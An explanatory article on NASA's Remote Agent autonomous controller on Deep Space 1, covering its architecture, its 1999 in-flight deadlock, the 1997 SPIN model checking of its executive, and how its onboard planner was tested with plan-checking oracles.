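# Verification of NASA's Remote Agent and its 1999 in-flight deadlock

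## What was the Remote Agent, and how did it run a spacecraft?

The Remote Agent was an artificial intelligence system that NASA flew on the space probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. It drew up a plan on board from a few goals, carried the plan out and diagnosed faults along the way. Engineers put it in command of the probe on May 17. Less than 24 hours later, it had started the probe's ion engine and failed to turn it off, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA center that managed the mission. The fault was in the executive, the component that carries out plans. Two of its threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, were each waiting for the other. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of fault in another part of the executive by model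 checking, an automatic search through every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. The agent ran again on May 21 and met the rest of its objectives.

### Deep Space 1 and the usual way of commanding a probe

Deep Space 1 was the first deep-space mission of NASA's New Millennium Program, which tested new technologies so that later science missions could rely on them. The probe left Earth on October 24, 1998 with twelve of them, including an ion engine, a navigation program that worked without help from the ground, and the Remote Agent. When the agent took over, the probe was nearly 120 million kilometers away, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. A radio signal takes between six and seven minutes to cover that distance, so nobody on Earth could have steered the probe moment by moment.

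Ground teams usually deal with this delay by writing a spacecraft's commands in advance. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues describe the process in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. The team agrees on a mission plan and turns it into a time-ordered list of commands, such as powering on a device, opening a valve or turning the antenna to Earth. It often runs the list on a simulator, compares the predicted behavior with what it wants, and revises the list. It then sends dozens or hundreds of commands to the spacecraft as a single block, and an onboard program issues each one at its scheduled time.

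This works as long as the spacecraft is in the state the team foresaw. If a component fails, onboard fault protection can sometimes repair the damage. Otherwise it aborts the sequence and puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a low-capability state in which it can survive for days or weeks while the ground team works out what to do. The mission loses whatever it had planned for that time. Outside scheduled contact periods, a spacecraft generally cannot request prompt help.

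Some maneuvers cannot wait for instructions from Earth. The Cassini probe, launched in October 1997, had to fire its main engine on arrival at Saturn or it would fail to enter orbit, so its engineers wrote a special command sequence for this maneuver. If the main engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup, restart the sequence and recompute how much of the burn remained. Pell and colleagues call Cassini the most autonomous spacecraft design up to then, but they point out that its software could not write a new sequence. Engineers had to plan the recovery in advance, and they would have had to repeat that work for every other phase of the flight. The Remote Agent was an attempt to get the same resilience with a general method, by generating sequences on board to suit the current situation.

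### From a goal to a command

*Remote Agent Experiment*, the developers' post-flight validation report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes four components. The mission manager stores the goals. The planner turns a set of goals and a starting state into a plan. The executive carries out the plan and sends commands. Livingstone infers the hardware's state, diagnoses faults and suggests repairs. The probe's ordinary flight software still drove the individual devices, and the agent commanded only some of the subsystems: the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control (which way the probe points) and a set of power switches.

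Operators gave this system instructions through a mission profile, a list of goals covering a long period, which they could edit by radio. For the experiment, the profile contained two goals. One was an hour of orbit determination every day, and the other was "Thrust the IPS engine for at most 12 hours", where IPS stands for ion propulsion system.

Orbit determination means working out where the probe is. The mission manager selects this goal for the coming planning period, which typically lasts several days. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, explains that the mission manager then combines the selected goals with the state the executive expects the spacecraft to be in when the period starts, and gives the whole problem to the planner. The planner works from a description of the spacecraft in which orbit determination requires pictures of certain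 asteroids. It gets a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and adds a task of taking images. The description also requires the camera to point at the asteroid while it takes the images, so the planner adds a turn if the probe is facing elsewhere.

The finished plan goes to the executive, which breaks the imaging task into commands to the camera and sends them one at a time, checking throughout that the camera stays on. Livingstone receives a copy of each command, predicts what the sensors should read if the command worked, and compares that with the actual readings.

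Suppose the executive sends a command to turn on the camera, but the current sensor detects no current. Livingstone computes which component failure would best explain the reading and reports it to the executive, which requests a remedy. The remedy may be to send the command again, reset a device, or reconfigure the spacecraft to use a backup. If the remedy works and the plan allowed enough spare time, the imaging task continues. If every remedy fails, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that treats the camera as broken. In many such cases, a conventional spacecraft would have gone into safe mode.

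All four components separate the rules of the spacecraft from the code that reasons about them, which matters a good deal for checking them. In conventional flight software, the programmer mixes these rules with the instructions for what to do next. At best, engineers also write the rules out separately as flight rules, operating constraints they can use to check a finished command sequence. The Remote Agent keeps the rules in a domain model, a set of declarations about the spacecraft, and leaves the reasoning to general-purpose code that Bernard and colleagues call the engine of each component. A new mission would need a new model but could keep the engines. A fault can therefore be either a false or missing statement in the model or an ordinary programming error in an engine, such as the one that caused the deadlock of May 1999.

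### How the planner builds a plan

The planner represents each aspect of the spacecraft that changes over time as a timeline. A timeline is a row of tokens, and each token is an activity or state that fills an interval, such as "turning to the asteroid", "pointing at the asteroid" or "camera off". The planner treats actions and states alike because holding still can take time and consume power, just as moving does. Some timelines hold goals, some record the expected health of a device, some exist only for the planner's bookkeeping, and the rest hold the tokens that the executive will carry out.

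Each type of token comes with a compatibility, a pattern of constraints that other tokens in the plan have to satisfy. Engineers write these in a stylized notation, the Domain Description Language. Bernard and colleagues illustrate it with thrusting. A thrusting token has a heading, a level and a duration. Let it run from time *s* to time *e*. Its compatibility then makes four demands:

- A token for constant pointing along the same heading must contain it, so that if the pointing lasts from *p* to *q*, then *p* ≤ *s* and *e* ≤ *q*.
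- A standby token of the ion engine must end exactly at *s*.
- Another standby token must begin exactly at *e*.
- The thrusting adds 2,416 watts to the power in use between *s* and *e*.

The pointing token must also come directly after a legal turn, and before that turn the probe must have been pointing steadily at something else. The attitude-control software determines whether the turn is legal and how long it takes.

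Suppose the planner tries to place a thrusting token just after the camera finishes imaging an asteroid. Thrusting requires a token for constant pointing along the thrust heading, which the plan lacks, so the planner adds one. That token requires a turn before it, so the planner adds a turn too. The turn must follow a period of steady pointing, which the plan already contains because the probe was pointing at the asteroid. Thrusting can now begin no earlier than the end of the turn. Another rule forbids taking images while thrusting, so thrusting must end early enough for the probe to turn back before the next imaging period. The planner must also keep the total power draw below what the solar panels can deliver, which the operations team predicts and puts in the mission profile.

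Each of these rules is easy to understand, but they are hard to satisfy in combination, so the planner searches for a plan that works. It starts with an incomplete plan, containing the initial state and the goals, and adds constraints one decision at a time. When it reaches a dead end, it backtracks chronologically, which means it undoes its most recent decision and tries another option. If no option works there, it goes back to the decision before that, and so on. If the mistake was an early decision, the planner may try many useless variations of later ones before it gets back to it, a problem called thrashing. Engineers therefore supply heuristics, rules of thumb about which option to try first. These affect whether the planner converges, that is, whether it finds a plan within its time limit.

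The thrusting rule is a textbook fragment, and the model that flew was larger, with separate tokens for starting up the ion engine and shutting it down. The entries in Bernard and colleagues' summary table add up to 18 timelines, 33 types of value that they could take, and 48 compatibilities. The plans were modest in size, each with 15 to 25 activities for the executive to perform, 50 to 80 tokens in all, and 90 to 134 constraints. The planner took between 50 and 90 minutes to produce one, using about a quarter of a 20-megahertz radiation-hardened processor. At that speed it could prepare the next plan while the current one was running, or replace a broken plan while the probe sat in standby. It could not react within seconds, and the developers did not propose it for that. The executive and Livingstone handled quick reactions.

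### How the executive and Livingstone carry it out

The planner's plan gives a range of times for each activity, and the executive settles the actual times as events unfold. In the prototype that Pell and colleagues describe, the executive has one thread for each timeline and a three-part procedure for each type of token: a condition that must hold before the activity starts, a condition that must hold before it ends, and a body that carries out the activity. When the next token on a timeline can start, the executive ends the procedure for the current one and moves on. When the probe takes pictures, for example, the turn must finish before steady pointing can begin, and the camera's thread cannot start its imaging token until the attitude thread has reached the pointing token. After the last picture, the attitude thread may turn the probe away.

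By design, the threads constantly wait for one another. The order in which they act depends on timings that can differ from run to run, such as how long the spacecraft takes to turn or when a device confirms a command. The executive also records the conditions that running tasks depend on, such as a switch being on. If a condition stops holding, the executive interrupts those tasks and tries to restore the condition. Developers write the executive's procedures in a purpose-built language that lets them specify several methods for reaching the same goal. For example, the executive uses one method to reach a thrust level if the ion engine is on standby and another if it is already thrusting.

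Livingstone's model describes each component as a machine with several modes. A power switch has seven: on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. The unknown mode covers failures nobody anticipated, because it is consistent with any behavior. To work out the spacecraft's state, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of modes that agrees with the sensor readings. To find a repair, it runs the same search over the same model for the set of commands that restores what the executive needs with the least effort. The model is qualitative and represents a current only as zero or nonzero, which makes it easier to write and check.

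Repairs have to take the whole spacecraft into account because components share hardware. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that swiveled the ion engine and the one that rotated the solar panels communicated with the main computer through a single electronics board. Switching that board off and on might fix a fault in one mechanism, but it would also interrupt control of the other.

### Six levels of autonomy and one way to switch it off

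Bernard and colleagues list six levels at which operators could run the Remote Agent, so a mission could use it without handing over full control.

| Level | Ground team | Onboard planner | Onboard executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepares real-time commands | No role | No role |
| 2 | Prepares a sequence | No role | Executes the sequence |
| 3 | Prepares a plan and sends it as a script | No role | Executes the plan |
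| 4 | Prepares a plan and sends it to the planner as goals | Confirms the plan and passes it on | Executes the plan |
| 5 | Prepares a plan with some goals left open | Completes the plan | Executes the plan |
| 6 | Defines goals | Prepares the plan | Executes the plan |

The developers designed the experiment to start at level 3, to build confidence, and then move to level 6. At level 3, engineers can read and rehearse a plan before sending it to the spacecraft. At level 6, the onboard planner creates the plan, and this prospect made mission operators most uneasy. Levels 3 to 6 differ only in where the plan comes from. The executive does the same work in all four, so a fault in its handling of threads threatens a plan written on the ground as much as one from the onboard planner.

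In case something went wrong, the project controlled the agent through a program called the RAX Manager (RAX stood for Remote Agent Experiment), which was part of the ordinary flight software and on board from launch. Every message between the agent and the rest of the spacecraft went through the manager. A start message made it unpack the agent's program and run it, a stop message made it end the experiment in an orderly way, and an abort message made it kill the agent's process after an abnormality. When the agent was not running, the manager discarded all messages addressed to the agent, so other programs did not need to account for whether it was running.

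A single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could disable the agent entirely. To shut it down, the manager cut all communication between the agent and the flight software, then stopped the agent's process. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control was important in convincing the Deep Space 1 project that controllers could easily take back the spacecraft. The developers also set the agent to respond to faults at a slightly lower threshold than fault protection, so that the agent would try to fix a problem first. If it didn't succeed soon enough, fault protection would terminate it and take over.

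Nayak and colleagues reasoned that an agent anyone could switch off at once could harm the spacecraft only by using up memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or by sending improper commands. The team tested or reviewed for each of these. The reasoning is sound for those harms, but it applies less well to an agent that stops sending commands while the ion engine is running and its own processes look healthy. Somebody then has to notice that an expected command has not come, as the people watching the telemetry did on May 18.

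Bernard and colleagues argue that the agent posed the same kind of risk as conventional flight software. They note that fault protection and attitude control already act on the current state of the spacecraft rather than on direct orders, and that engineers gain confidence in them by testing. The comparison is fair but limited. In the same report, they concede that an autonomous system has a very large range of possible behaviors, and that checking every situation would take an unmanageable number of tests.

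### From flight software to experiment

Work on the Remote Agent began in May 1995, when spacecraft engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and artificial intelligence researchers from JPL and Ames set out to build a prototype in six months. They demonstrated it on a simulation of Cassini's arrival at Saturn. Pell and colleagues date the demonstration to October, while Bernard and colleagues date it to November. The prototype planned the maneuver, carried it out, and replanned through a wide variety of failures, some of which were unintended errors in the simulator.

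Because of this, NASA chose the agent as part of the flight software for Deep Space 1, and its developers joined the probe's flight software team in December 1995. Integrating it was difficult. Aljabri, Bernard and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Infusion of autonomy technology into space missions* that the impact of bringing such technology into a flight project "was a big surprise", and that the lessons were cultural as well as technical. In March 1997 the project overhauled its autonomy software, using the software of an earlier probe, Mars Pathfinder, as the new base. The Remote Agent became an experiment of at most six days, to run during a quiet stretch of the cruise.

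The change also meant that the developers had to keep contact to a minimum with the flight team, which was building the rest of the software. Apart from agreeing on the interfaces and delivering the RAX Manager in December 1997, they had no significant dealings with that team until February 1999, three months before the experiment. The agent first ran with the actual flight software in November 1998, when the probe was already in space, and did not produce and execute a plan with it until a month later.

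The Remote Agent effort cost $8 million in total. The prototype cost $0.5 million, the subsequent period as flight software cost $4.5 million, and the experiment, which ran from April 1997 to June 1999, cost the remaining $3 million.

### Threads, races and model checking

A computer with one processor runs many threads by switching between them, giving each a moment at a time. A switch can happen between almost any two instructions. This usually does no harm, but it sometimes causes faults.

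The Remote Agent was artificial intelligence software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in May 1999. It ran several threads at once, and some had to wait for others. A thread that needed a result from another would check whether it was ready and, if not, sleep until the other thread signalled. This usually worked, but during the flight one thread sent its signal after the other had checked and before it had started waiting. The second thread therefore missed the signal and went to sleep. The first could not continue until the second responded, so both waited indefinitely.

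Anna and Ben represent two threads. Their arrangement contains a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on who acts first. If Anna had finished a minute later, the bell would have woken Ben. Instead, he missed the signal because it came after he decided to wait but before he was asleep. The result is a deadlock, in which each waits for the other and neither can proceed. A critical section, a stretch of activity during which nobody else may interfere, prevents this. If Anna has to leave the counter and the bell alone from the moment Ben looks until he is in bed, he will always be there when the bell rings. Bernard and colleagues traced the in-flight failure to a missing critical section in the executive's code, which left two threads each waiting for an event from the other.

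Watching the household for a year might never reveal the problem, because Anna has to finish during the half minute that Ben spends on the stairs. Testing a program has the same limit, because each run shows only one order of events. Model checking goes through all of them. Ben can be in four situations (looking, on the stairs, asleep, cooking), Anna in three (making sauce, about to ring, waiting for the pan) and the counter in two (bare or not), so there are at most 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. A model checker starts from the first state, follows every step that either person could take next, and checks whether each state it reaches satisfies a stated property, here that somebody can always move. It finds the bad state after four steps: Ben leaves for the stairs, Anna puts out the sauce, Anna rings, Ben lies down. It then prints those steps so that the programmer can see how the fault happens.

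The number of states to check can be very large. Ten threads with ten situations each have up to ten billion joint states, and a real program has far more than ten situations per thread. Engineers therefore check an abstraction, a smaller model that leaves out whatever they judge irrelevant. The result holds for the program only if they judged correctly, and only for the part they modeled. Before the Remote Agent flew, they had modeled only part of its executive. The developers tested the planner with a program that checked the plans it produced.

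## What did the 1997 model check of the executive find?

In April and May 1997, Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix, of the Automated Software Engineering group at Ames, wrote a simplified model of the executive's bottom layer and searched the model with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Laboratories. They found five errors, four of which arose because threads interfered with one another. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes the work as a feasibility study. The agent's formal qualification for flight relied on conventional testing.

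The executive had three layers. The bottom layer, core services, acted as a small operating system for concurrent tasks. The middle layer contained engine modules, including the one that worked through the plan, and the top layer contained mission-specific programs. Programmers wrote all three in a multi-threaded version of Lisp, extended with ESL, a set of constructs from JPL. The 1997 analysis examined the core services, which the upper layers used whenever they started, stopped or interrupted a task.

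### How SPIN covers the orders that tests miss

Suppose two threads have ten steps each, and the processor may switch between them after any step. Each run is an interleaving, a sequence of all twenty steps that keeps each thread's own steps in order. Choosing which ten of the twenty places go to one thread determines the whole sequence, so there are 20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible interleavings. With a third thread of ten steps, there are more than 5.5 trillion.

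A test runs one of these interleavings, which the tester does not choose. Repeating the test may produce the same order or a different one, and the tester usually cannot tell which. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, points out that passing a test therefore does not guarantee correct behavior even in the scenario it covered.

SPIN itself controls the order in which processes take steps. It works on a model written in PROMELA, a language that describes a system as a set of processes that share variables and pass messages through channels of limited size. From the initial state, SPIN runs one step of one process, then one step of the same or another process, and continues until the path can go no further. It then backs up to the last state in which a different process could have moved and follows that branch. It stores the states it reaches and stops following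 any path that leads to a stored state, because it needs to search from each state only once.

Storing states saves a lot of work. If the two threads of ten steps share no data, the state depends only on how many steps each has taken, from zero to ten. All 184,756 interleavings therefore pass through just 11 × 11 = 121 states. Shared variables add more states, because the same two positions can then occur with different values. SPIN also uses partial-order reduction. When two steps touch unrelated data, either order leads to the same state, so SPIN can often follow just one of them.

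SPIN can guarantee a complete search only if the model has finitely many states. Holzmann (1997), SPIN's designer, explains that PROMELA models must therefore be bounded. SPIN can then determine whether a property holds, given enough memory and time. If the property fails, the user can use a simulator to replay the steps that led to the failure.

### The lock table, the database and the daemon

Before starting its main job, a task established the properties it depended on, such as the camera being on. Another task might need the camera off at the same time. To prevent such conflicts, the executive required each task to lock a property in a lock table before establishing it.

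Each entry also recorded whether the task had achieved the property yet. The executive kept a separate database of all the properties that currently held on board. Suppose the lock table contains a lock on "camera on" and the database has the camera off. If the task has not yet achieved the property, nothing is wrong, because it is still switching the camera on. If the entry is marked as achieved, the camera must have turned off while a task was relying on it. Havelund and colleagues call such a property broken.

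A daemon, a thread that runs in the background, checked for broken properties. It slept until the lock table or the database changed, then woke and compared the two. If it found a broken property, it had to interrupt the tasks that depended on that property and start a recovery. The executive could therefore stop a task in response to changed conditions on board only if the daemon woke at the right times.

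Havelund, Lowry and Penix translated this machinery into PROMELA by hand. They kept the important operations on the lock table, ignored most of the rest, and limited the number of tasks and properties to keep the search manageable. About 3,000 lines of Lisp became 500 lines of PROMELA. The translation was slow because Lisp is much more expressive than PROMELA. The daemon has the same structure in both versions, a short loop that checks the locks, tests whether anything has changed in the meantime, and goes to sleep if nothing has.

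The tutorial slides *Software Model Checking Tools and Trends at NASA* (Havelund, Pecheur and colleagues, 2000) call this the "meat-axe" approach to abstraction and describe translation by hand as "labor intensive and error-prone".

### What the executive was supposed to guarantee

A model checker also needs a statement of the properties the program should have. Ron Keesing and Barney Pell, of the Remote Agent's programming team, explained parts of the code to the analysts and suggested properties to verify, and the analysis concentrated on two.

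The release property is "A task releases all of its locks before it terminates". To check it, the analysts placed an assertion at the end of each task that the task holds no locks. SPIN reports any path on which a task reaches the assertion with a lock still in the table.

The abort property deals with broken properties. If the database comes to disagree with an entry in the lock table, every task that relies on that lock must terminate, either by its own action or because the daemon aborts it. A single assertion cannot easily express this, because the termination may come at any later moment. The analysts therefore wrote the property in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole runs of a program:

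□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed)

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". The formula requires that whenever a property breaks, the executive eventually informs all the tasks that depend on it, which in the model means that they terminate.

A run violates this formula if a property breaks and the tasks never end. Ordinary testing cannot establish that the tasks never end, because they might have ended a minute after the test stopped. SPIN can do so for a model, because an infinite run through finitely many states must eventually revisit a state. SPIN translates the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the infinite runs that violate the formula, and advances it in step with the model. If the combination accepts no run, the model satisfies the formula.

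The formula is a rather weak requirement for a spacecraft because "eventually" sets no deadline. A daemon that took a day to abort a task would satisfy it. This limitation came from SPIN. Pecheur notes that SPIN and the other model checkers then capable of heavy work represented the order of events but not the time between them.

### The signal that the daemon slept through

The model satisfied neither property. One error broke the release property and three broke the abort property. The fifth error was an inefficiency, code that ran twice when once was enough. Havelund and colleagues report "five concurrency errors" in their abstract, but in the body they class only four as concurrency errors and call the inefficiency non-serious. Pecheur also counts five concurrency bugs, and adds that the executive's developers considered four of them important.

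One of the errors that broke the abort property was in the daemon's loop. The same mistake in another part of the executive caused the deadlock in flight.

The executive's programmers had foreseen that the daemon could miss a signal if something changed while it was busy checking, so they gave each kind of event a counter that went up by one each time that event occurred. Before going to sleep, the daemon added the counters for database changes and lock-table changes and compared the sum with the one it had stored earlier. If the sums differed, it stored the new one and repeated the loop; otherwise, it called the function that put it to sleep.

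Suppose the database counter stands at 4, the lock-table counter at 3, and the daemon has stored the sum 7. With these numbers filled in, the failure that SPIN found goes like this:

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds them consistent.
2. It adds the counters, gets 7 again, and moves on to the call that will put it to sleep.
3. Before it makes the call, the processor switches to another thread. The camera goes off, the database changes, and the database counter rises to 5. The signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect on it.
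4. The processor switches back to the daemon, which makes the call and goes to sleep.

The counters now add up to 8, but the daemon will not check them again until something wakes it. Meanwhile, the task that needs the camera keeps running without it. A later change in the lock table or the database would wake the daemon, which would then detect the old inconsistency. If no such change occurs, the daemon sleeps indefinitely, the task never receives its abort, and the abort property fails.

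The counters had made this fault rarer without removing it. They had narrowed the period in which the daemon could miss a change from its whole check to the very few instructions between comparing the sums and starting to sleep. SPIN finds such an error as readily as any other because it explores thread switches wherever they could matter, regardless of how likely they are.

The analysts proposed putting the comparison and the call to sleep in a single critical section. A change before the comparison would then make the sums differ, and any later change would occur after the daemon was asleep and wake it.

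Two other flawed pieces of code also violated the abort property.

### The lock that outlived its task

The error in releasing locks arose when the daemon acted at a bad moment. To abort a task, the executive raised an exception, which makes a program leave its current work and jump to code that handles the emergency. The programmers had wrapped the body of every task in code that caught any exception and then released the task's locks. If an abort came while a task was taking a picture, this code caught the exception and released the locks correctly.

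The tutorial by Havelund and colleagues traces the error to the order of those two steps. A task released its locks after it had passed the code that caught exceptions, so an exception during the release ended the task immediately.

A fault could turn the camera off after the camera task has taken its pictures, while the task is releasing its lock on "camera on". The lock table would still list the property as locked and achieved, but the database would show the camera as off, so the daemon would abort the task. The task would then terminate without removing the lock. Another task that later needed the camera off would conflict with a lock whose owner no longer exists.

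Havelund and colleagues call this error particularly nasty, because the programmers had protected all of the code against such an interruption except the part that releases the locks. The proposed remedy was again a critical section, this time around that part. Pecheur writes that the developers fixed the concurrency bugs found in this analysis, but the mistake in the daemon still appeared elsewhere.

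### The cost of a model made by hand

The search took very little computing. For each version of the model, SPIN typically explored 3,000 to 200,000 states, using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory and taking 0.5 to 20 seconds. The searches were exhaustive, meaning that SPIN examined every reachable behavior of each version.

The human effort was far larger. Havelund and colleagues estimate that the modeling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the checking about one more week. The tutorial's figure of three person-months is consistent with this. Pecheur gives a lower figure for the modeling, about one and a half work-months, which appears to be the calendar time rather than the labor. He adds that SPIN could not handle the first versions of the model, so the analysts had to simplify it further.

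The modelers spent much of their time understanding a program they had not written. Pecheur suggests that the executive's designers would have found the modeling much easier because they knew the code, but they would have had trouble learning SPIN and reducing the model to a size it could handle. Few people had both kinds of knowledge, so specialists did the work separately from the normal software development.

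According to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, the group worked through 30 lines of source code per person per day in 1997. At that rate, one person would need over 330 working days to cover the subsystem that later deadlocked in flight, which Lowry puts at 10,000 lines. By 2002 the pace had risen to 1,000 lines a day, after the group built tools that did much of the translation and simplification.

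According to Havelund and colleagues, the programming team nonetheless said that the exercise had a major impact, located errors that would probably have gone undetected otherwise, and identified a major design flaw. Their abstract states more firmly that the developers acknowledge that testing would not have found the errors. Nobody gave the same code to a team of testers for comparison, so this remains the judgment of people who knew the program well. The flight later gave it some support, because the mistake found in the daemon had been repeated elsewhere in the executive and the ground tests had missed it.

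The three analysts presented a 21-page account in Paris on November 2, 1998, at the *SPIN98 Workshop* (1998), nine days after Deep Space 1 launched. The journal version, *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, by Havelund (2001) with Lowry and Penix, appeared two years after the flight and reported that an identical bug had caused the deadlock.

### What 500 lines can establish about 3,000

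SPIN's results apply to the Lisp program only to the extent that the PROMELA model behaves like it. A simplification can add behavior to the model. If the model omits a condition that blocks a path in the program, SPIN may follow that path and report an error that cannot occur in the program. A simplification can also remove behavior, which may cause SPIN to miss real errors.

Analysts can sometimes prove that a simplification only adds behavior to the model or only removes it. If it only adds behavior, a property like the two checked here that holds for the model also holds for the program, though some reported errors may be false alarms. Lowry calls this an over-approximation, and his group came to prefer it. If a simplification only removes behavior, every reported error is real, but the program may still have errors that the check missed. Havelund, Lowry and Penix made most of their simplifications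 informally and did not prove that they only added or only removed behavior.

Some of their cuts removed behavior. A model with a limited number of tasks cannot show what happens when more tasks compete for locks, and Pecheur warns that a property that holds for four components might fail for five. Other changes could have either removed behavior or added it. The daemon in the model keeps its stored sum in a single byte, which holds only numbers from 0 to 255, whereas a Lisp integer can grow as large as memory allows. After enough events, the model's daemon could therefore behave differently from the original.

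The missing proof mattered little for the errors that SPIN reported, because each report included a sequence of steps that a programmer could trace through the Lisp code to see whether they were possible there. Every error that SPIN found in the model turned out to be an error in the code as well.

No comparable check exists for errors that SPIN did not report, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some when simplifying. If SPIN had found nothing, the engineers would have learned only that two properties held for a few tasks in a reduced version of the lock table. For this reason, Pecheur notes, some people call model checking a falsification method, a way to prove systems wrong rather than right. He sees it as a complement to testing, which runs the actual code and so catches mistakes in details that a model omits.

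Havelund, Lowry and Penix were also somewhat fortunate in what they kept. Analysts normally choose the property first and then discard whatever is irrelevant to it. They simplified the program before anyone had stated the properties, and both properties turned out to concern the locks they had kept. Havelund and colleagues find it interesting that such an ad hoc approach was so effective.

The same kind of fault as the daemon's could exist wherever a thread tested a counter and then went to sleep. But the group had set out to evaluate model checking and had no mandate to check the rest of the executive.

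## How was the planner tested before flight?

Engineers tested the planner that flew on Deep Space 1 but did not prove it correct. In flight, nobody would review a plan before the executive began to carry it out, so confidence in the planner had to come from plans it had produced on the ground. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested the planner and which problems remained open.

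Smith and colleagues ran the planner on a few hundred problems and checked the results with test oracles, programs that decide whether a test result is correct. They did this instead of proving that the domain model entails the requirements on the spacecraft, which would have meant that no plan consistent with the model could violate one. They thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the problem was almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case.

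The planner could fail by not converging within the time limit, which would leave the spacecraft without a plan, or by returning a plan that broke a requirement. The executive put the spacecraft into a harmless idle state before requesting a plan, so the mission would lose time and goals if none arrived. A wrong plan was more dangerous because the executive would carry it out.

Convergence was easy to judge because the oracle only had to check whether the planner produced a plan in time. But convergence could not be guaranteed. The number of partial plans the planner might have to search grows exponentially, so some solvable problems will always take it longer than the limit. The testers aimed to show that it converged on all the most likely problems and on a high proportion of the rest. Checking whether a plan was correct required a much more elaborate program.

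### Checking a plan with a database

*Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes the plan checker that Feather and Smith built to compare every token of a plan with the domain model, which would have been slow and tedious by hand. The program loaded a finished plan into a database and queried it for broken constraints.

Each compatibility in the domain model contained one or more clauses. Feather and Smith had more than 200 temporal constraints to check, counting each lowest-level clause separately. They expected the constraints to change during development, so they wrote a translator that turned any constraint in the planner's language into a database query. When the model changed, they translated the whole set again, and they had to correct something by hand only once.

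One constraint concerned the schedule of the ion engine, which alternated between thrust segments and idle segments with no gaps. Slightly simplified, its translation reads:

∀x (idle(x) → ∃y (thrust(y) ∧ meets(x, y)))

Every idle segment in the plan must "meet" a thrust segment, which means it must end exactly when the thrust segment begins. When an idle segment ends at 14:00, the plan passes if a thrust segment starts at 14:00 but fails if thrusting starts at 14:05. The model also required each idle segment to begin exactly when a thrust segment ended. The translator made that a separate query so that a failure would show whether the problem was at the start or the end of the idle segment.

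The planner's other constraints had the same general form: if the plan contains a token A, it must also contain a token B that has a certain temporal relation to A. Some also constrained the tokens' parameters, for example by requiring two tokens to have the same value.

Checking whether a plan satisfies such a statement is far easier than finding a plan that does. A large plan of 80 tokens has at most 80 × 80 = 6,400 ordered pairs to check for a constraint that relates two tokens, and fewer than 1.3 million for 200 such constraints. The planner has to choose the tokens and their order. Thirty choices with two options each give more than a billion combinations, and an early choice that looks harmless may rule out every solution. Feather and Smith connect this with the computer scientist Manuel Blum's idea of a simple checker, a small program that verifies the output of a more complicated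 one. Their checker took about two minutes per plan and did no searching.

The planning experts soon found that they needed more detail than "pass". A plan with no idle segments trivially satisfies the constraint above, so the checker reported such cases separately from those where it had found a matching thrust segment. It also listed the segment that satisfied each constraint. If a constraint extended past the end of the plan, the report included what the next plan would have to satisfy.

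The checker could itself be wrong. Feather, who wasn't a planning expert, learned many details of the constraint language only when the program reported many errors in a good plan. Real anomalies were rare, so he came to treat a large number of reported ones as a sign that he had misunderstood something. Mistakes that made the checker accept a bad plan were harder to notice. To find them, he put errors into real plans to see whether the checker reported them.

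He also used a redundancy in the plans. Along with its schedule of activities, each plan contained a rationale, a record of the constraints the planner had taken into account. The checker independently determined which constraints applied and compared its list with the rationale. A constraint that appeared in only one of them meant there was an error in either the checker or the planner.

### Why the domain model could not be the only standard

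Comparing plans with the domain model tests whether the planner's engine enforces the model, but not whether the model is correct. If the engineers had left out the rule that the probe must not take images while thrusting, the planner could have scheduled both at once, and a checker that used only the model's constraints would have passed the plan.

The team therefore needed a second specification. Smith and colleagues wrote a small set of requirements in first-order predicate logic, the "for every" and "there exists" notation used above. Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of these requirements for accuracy and completeness. The checker then tested each plan against both the requirements and the model.

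Smith also checked whether the modelers had translated their rules correctly. The planner's language allowed only certain forms of constraint, so the modelers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several less obvious ones that together were meant to have the same effect. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could often write the original rule as a single query. If a plan satisfied all the pieces but broke the original rule, the modelers had split it incorrectly.

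The testers acknowledged gaps in this arrangement. The engineers might overlook a missing requirement, and the English version they approved might differ from the formula the checker used. Each test also covered only the plan the planner happened to produce for one problem. Whether a few hundred plans could represent all the others depended on how the testers chose the problems.

### Choosing a few hundred problems from billions

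Smith and colleagues described a planning problem with twenty parameters, including the plan's start time, the direction the probe was pointing, the state and health of the camera, the goals for thrusting and imaging, and the duration of turns. Some parameters could take infinitely many values, so a test engineer picked a few for each, usually by intuition about where the planner's behavior might change. When intuition gave no guidance, the engineer chose a high, a middle and a low value.

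Even this reduced list, with two to ten values per parameter, allows about 30 billion combinations if one ignores the restrictions among the parameters. The team used two methods to select a manageable number.

For a smaller example, suppose there are three parameters with three values each: the initial attitude (toward Earth, toward an asteroid, or in the thrust direction), a latency setting that controls the minimum length of activities (1, 4 or 10), and the duration of a turn (30, 300 or 1,200 seconds). Testing every combination would take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cases.

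The *all-values* method starts from a baseline that is known to work, say Earth, 4 and 300, and changes one parameter at a time. Each parameter has two values besides the baseline, so the method needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 cases. In general, for *n* parameters where parameter *i* has *v*ᵢ values, the number is

1 + Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (*v*ᵢ − 1).

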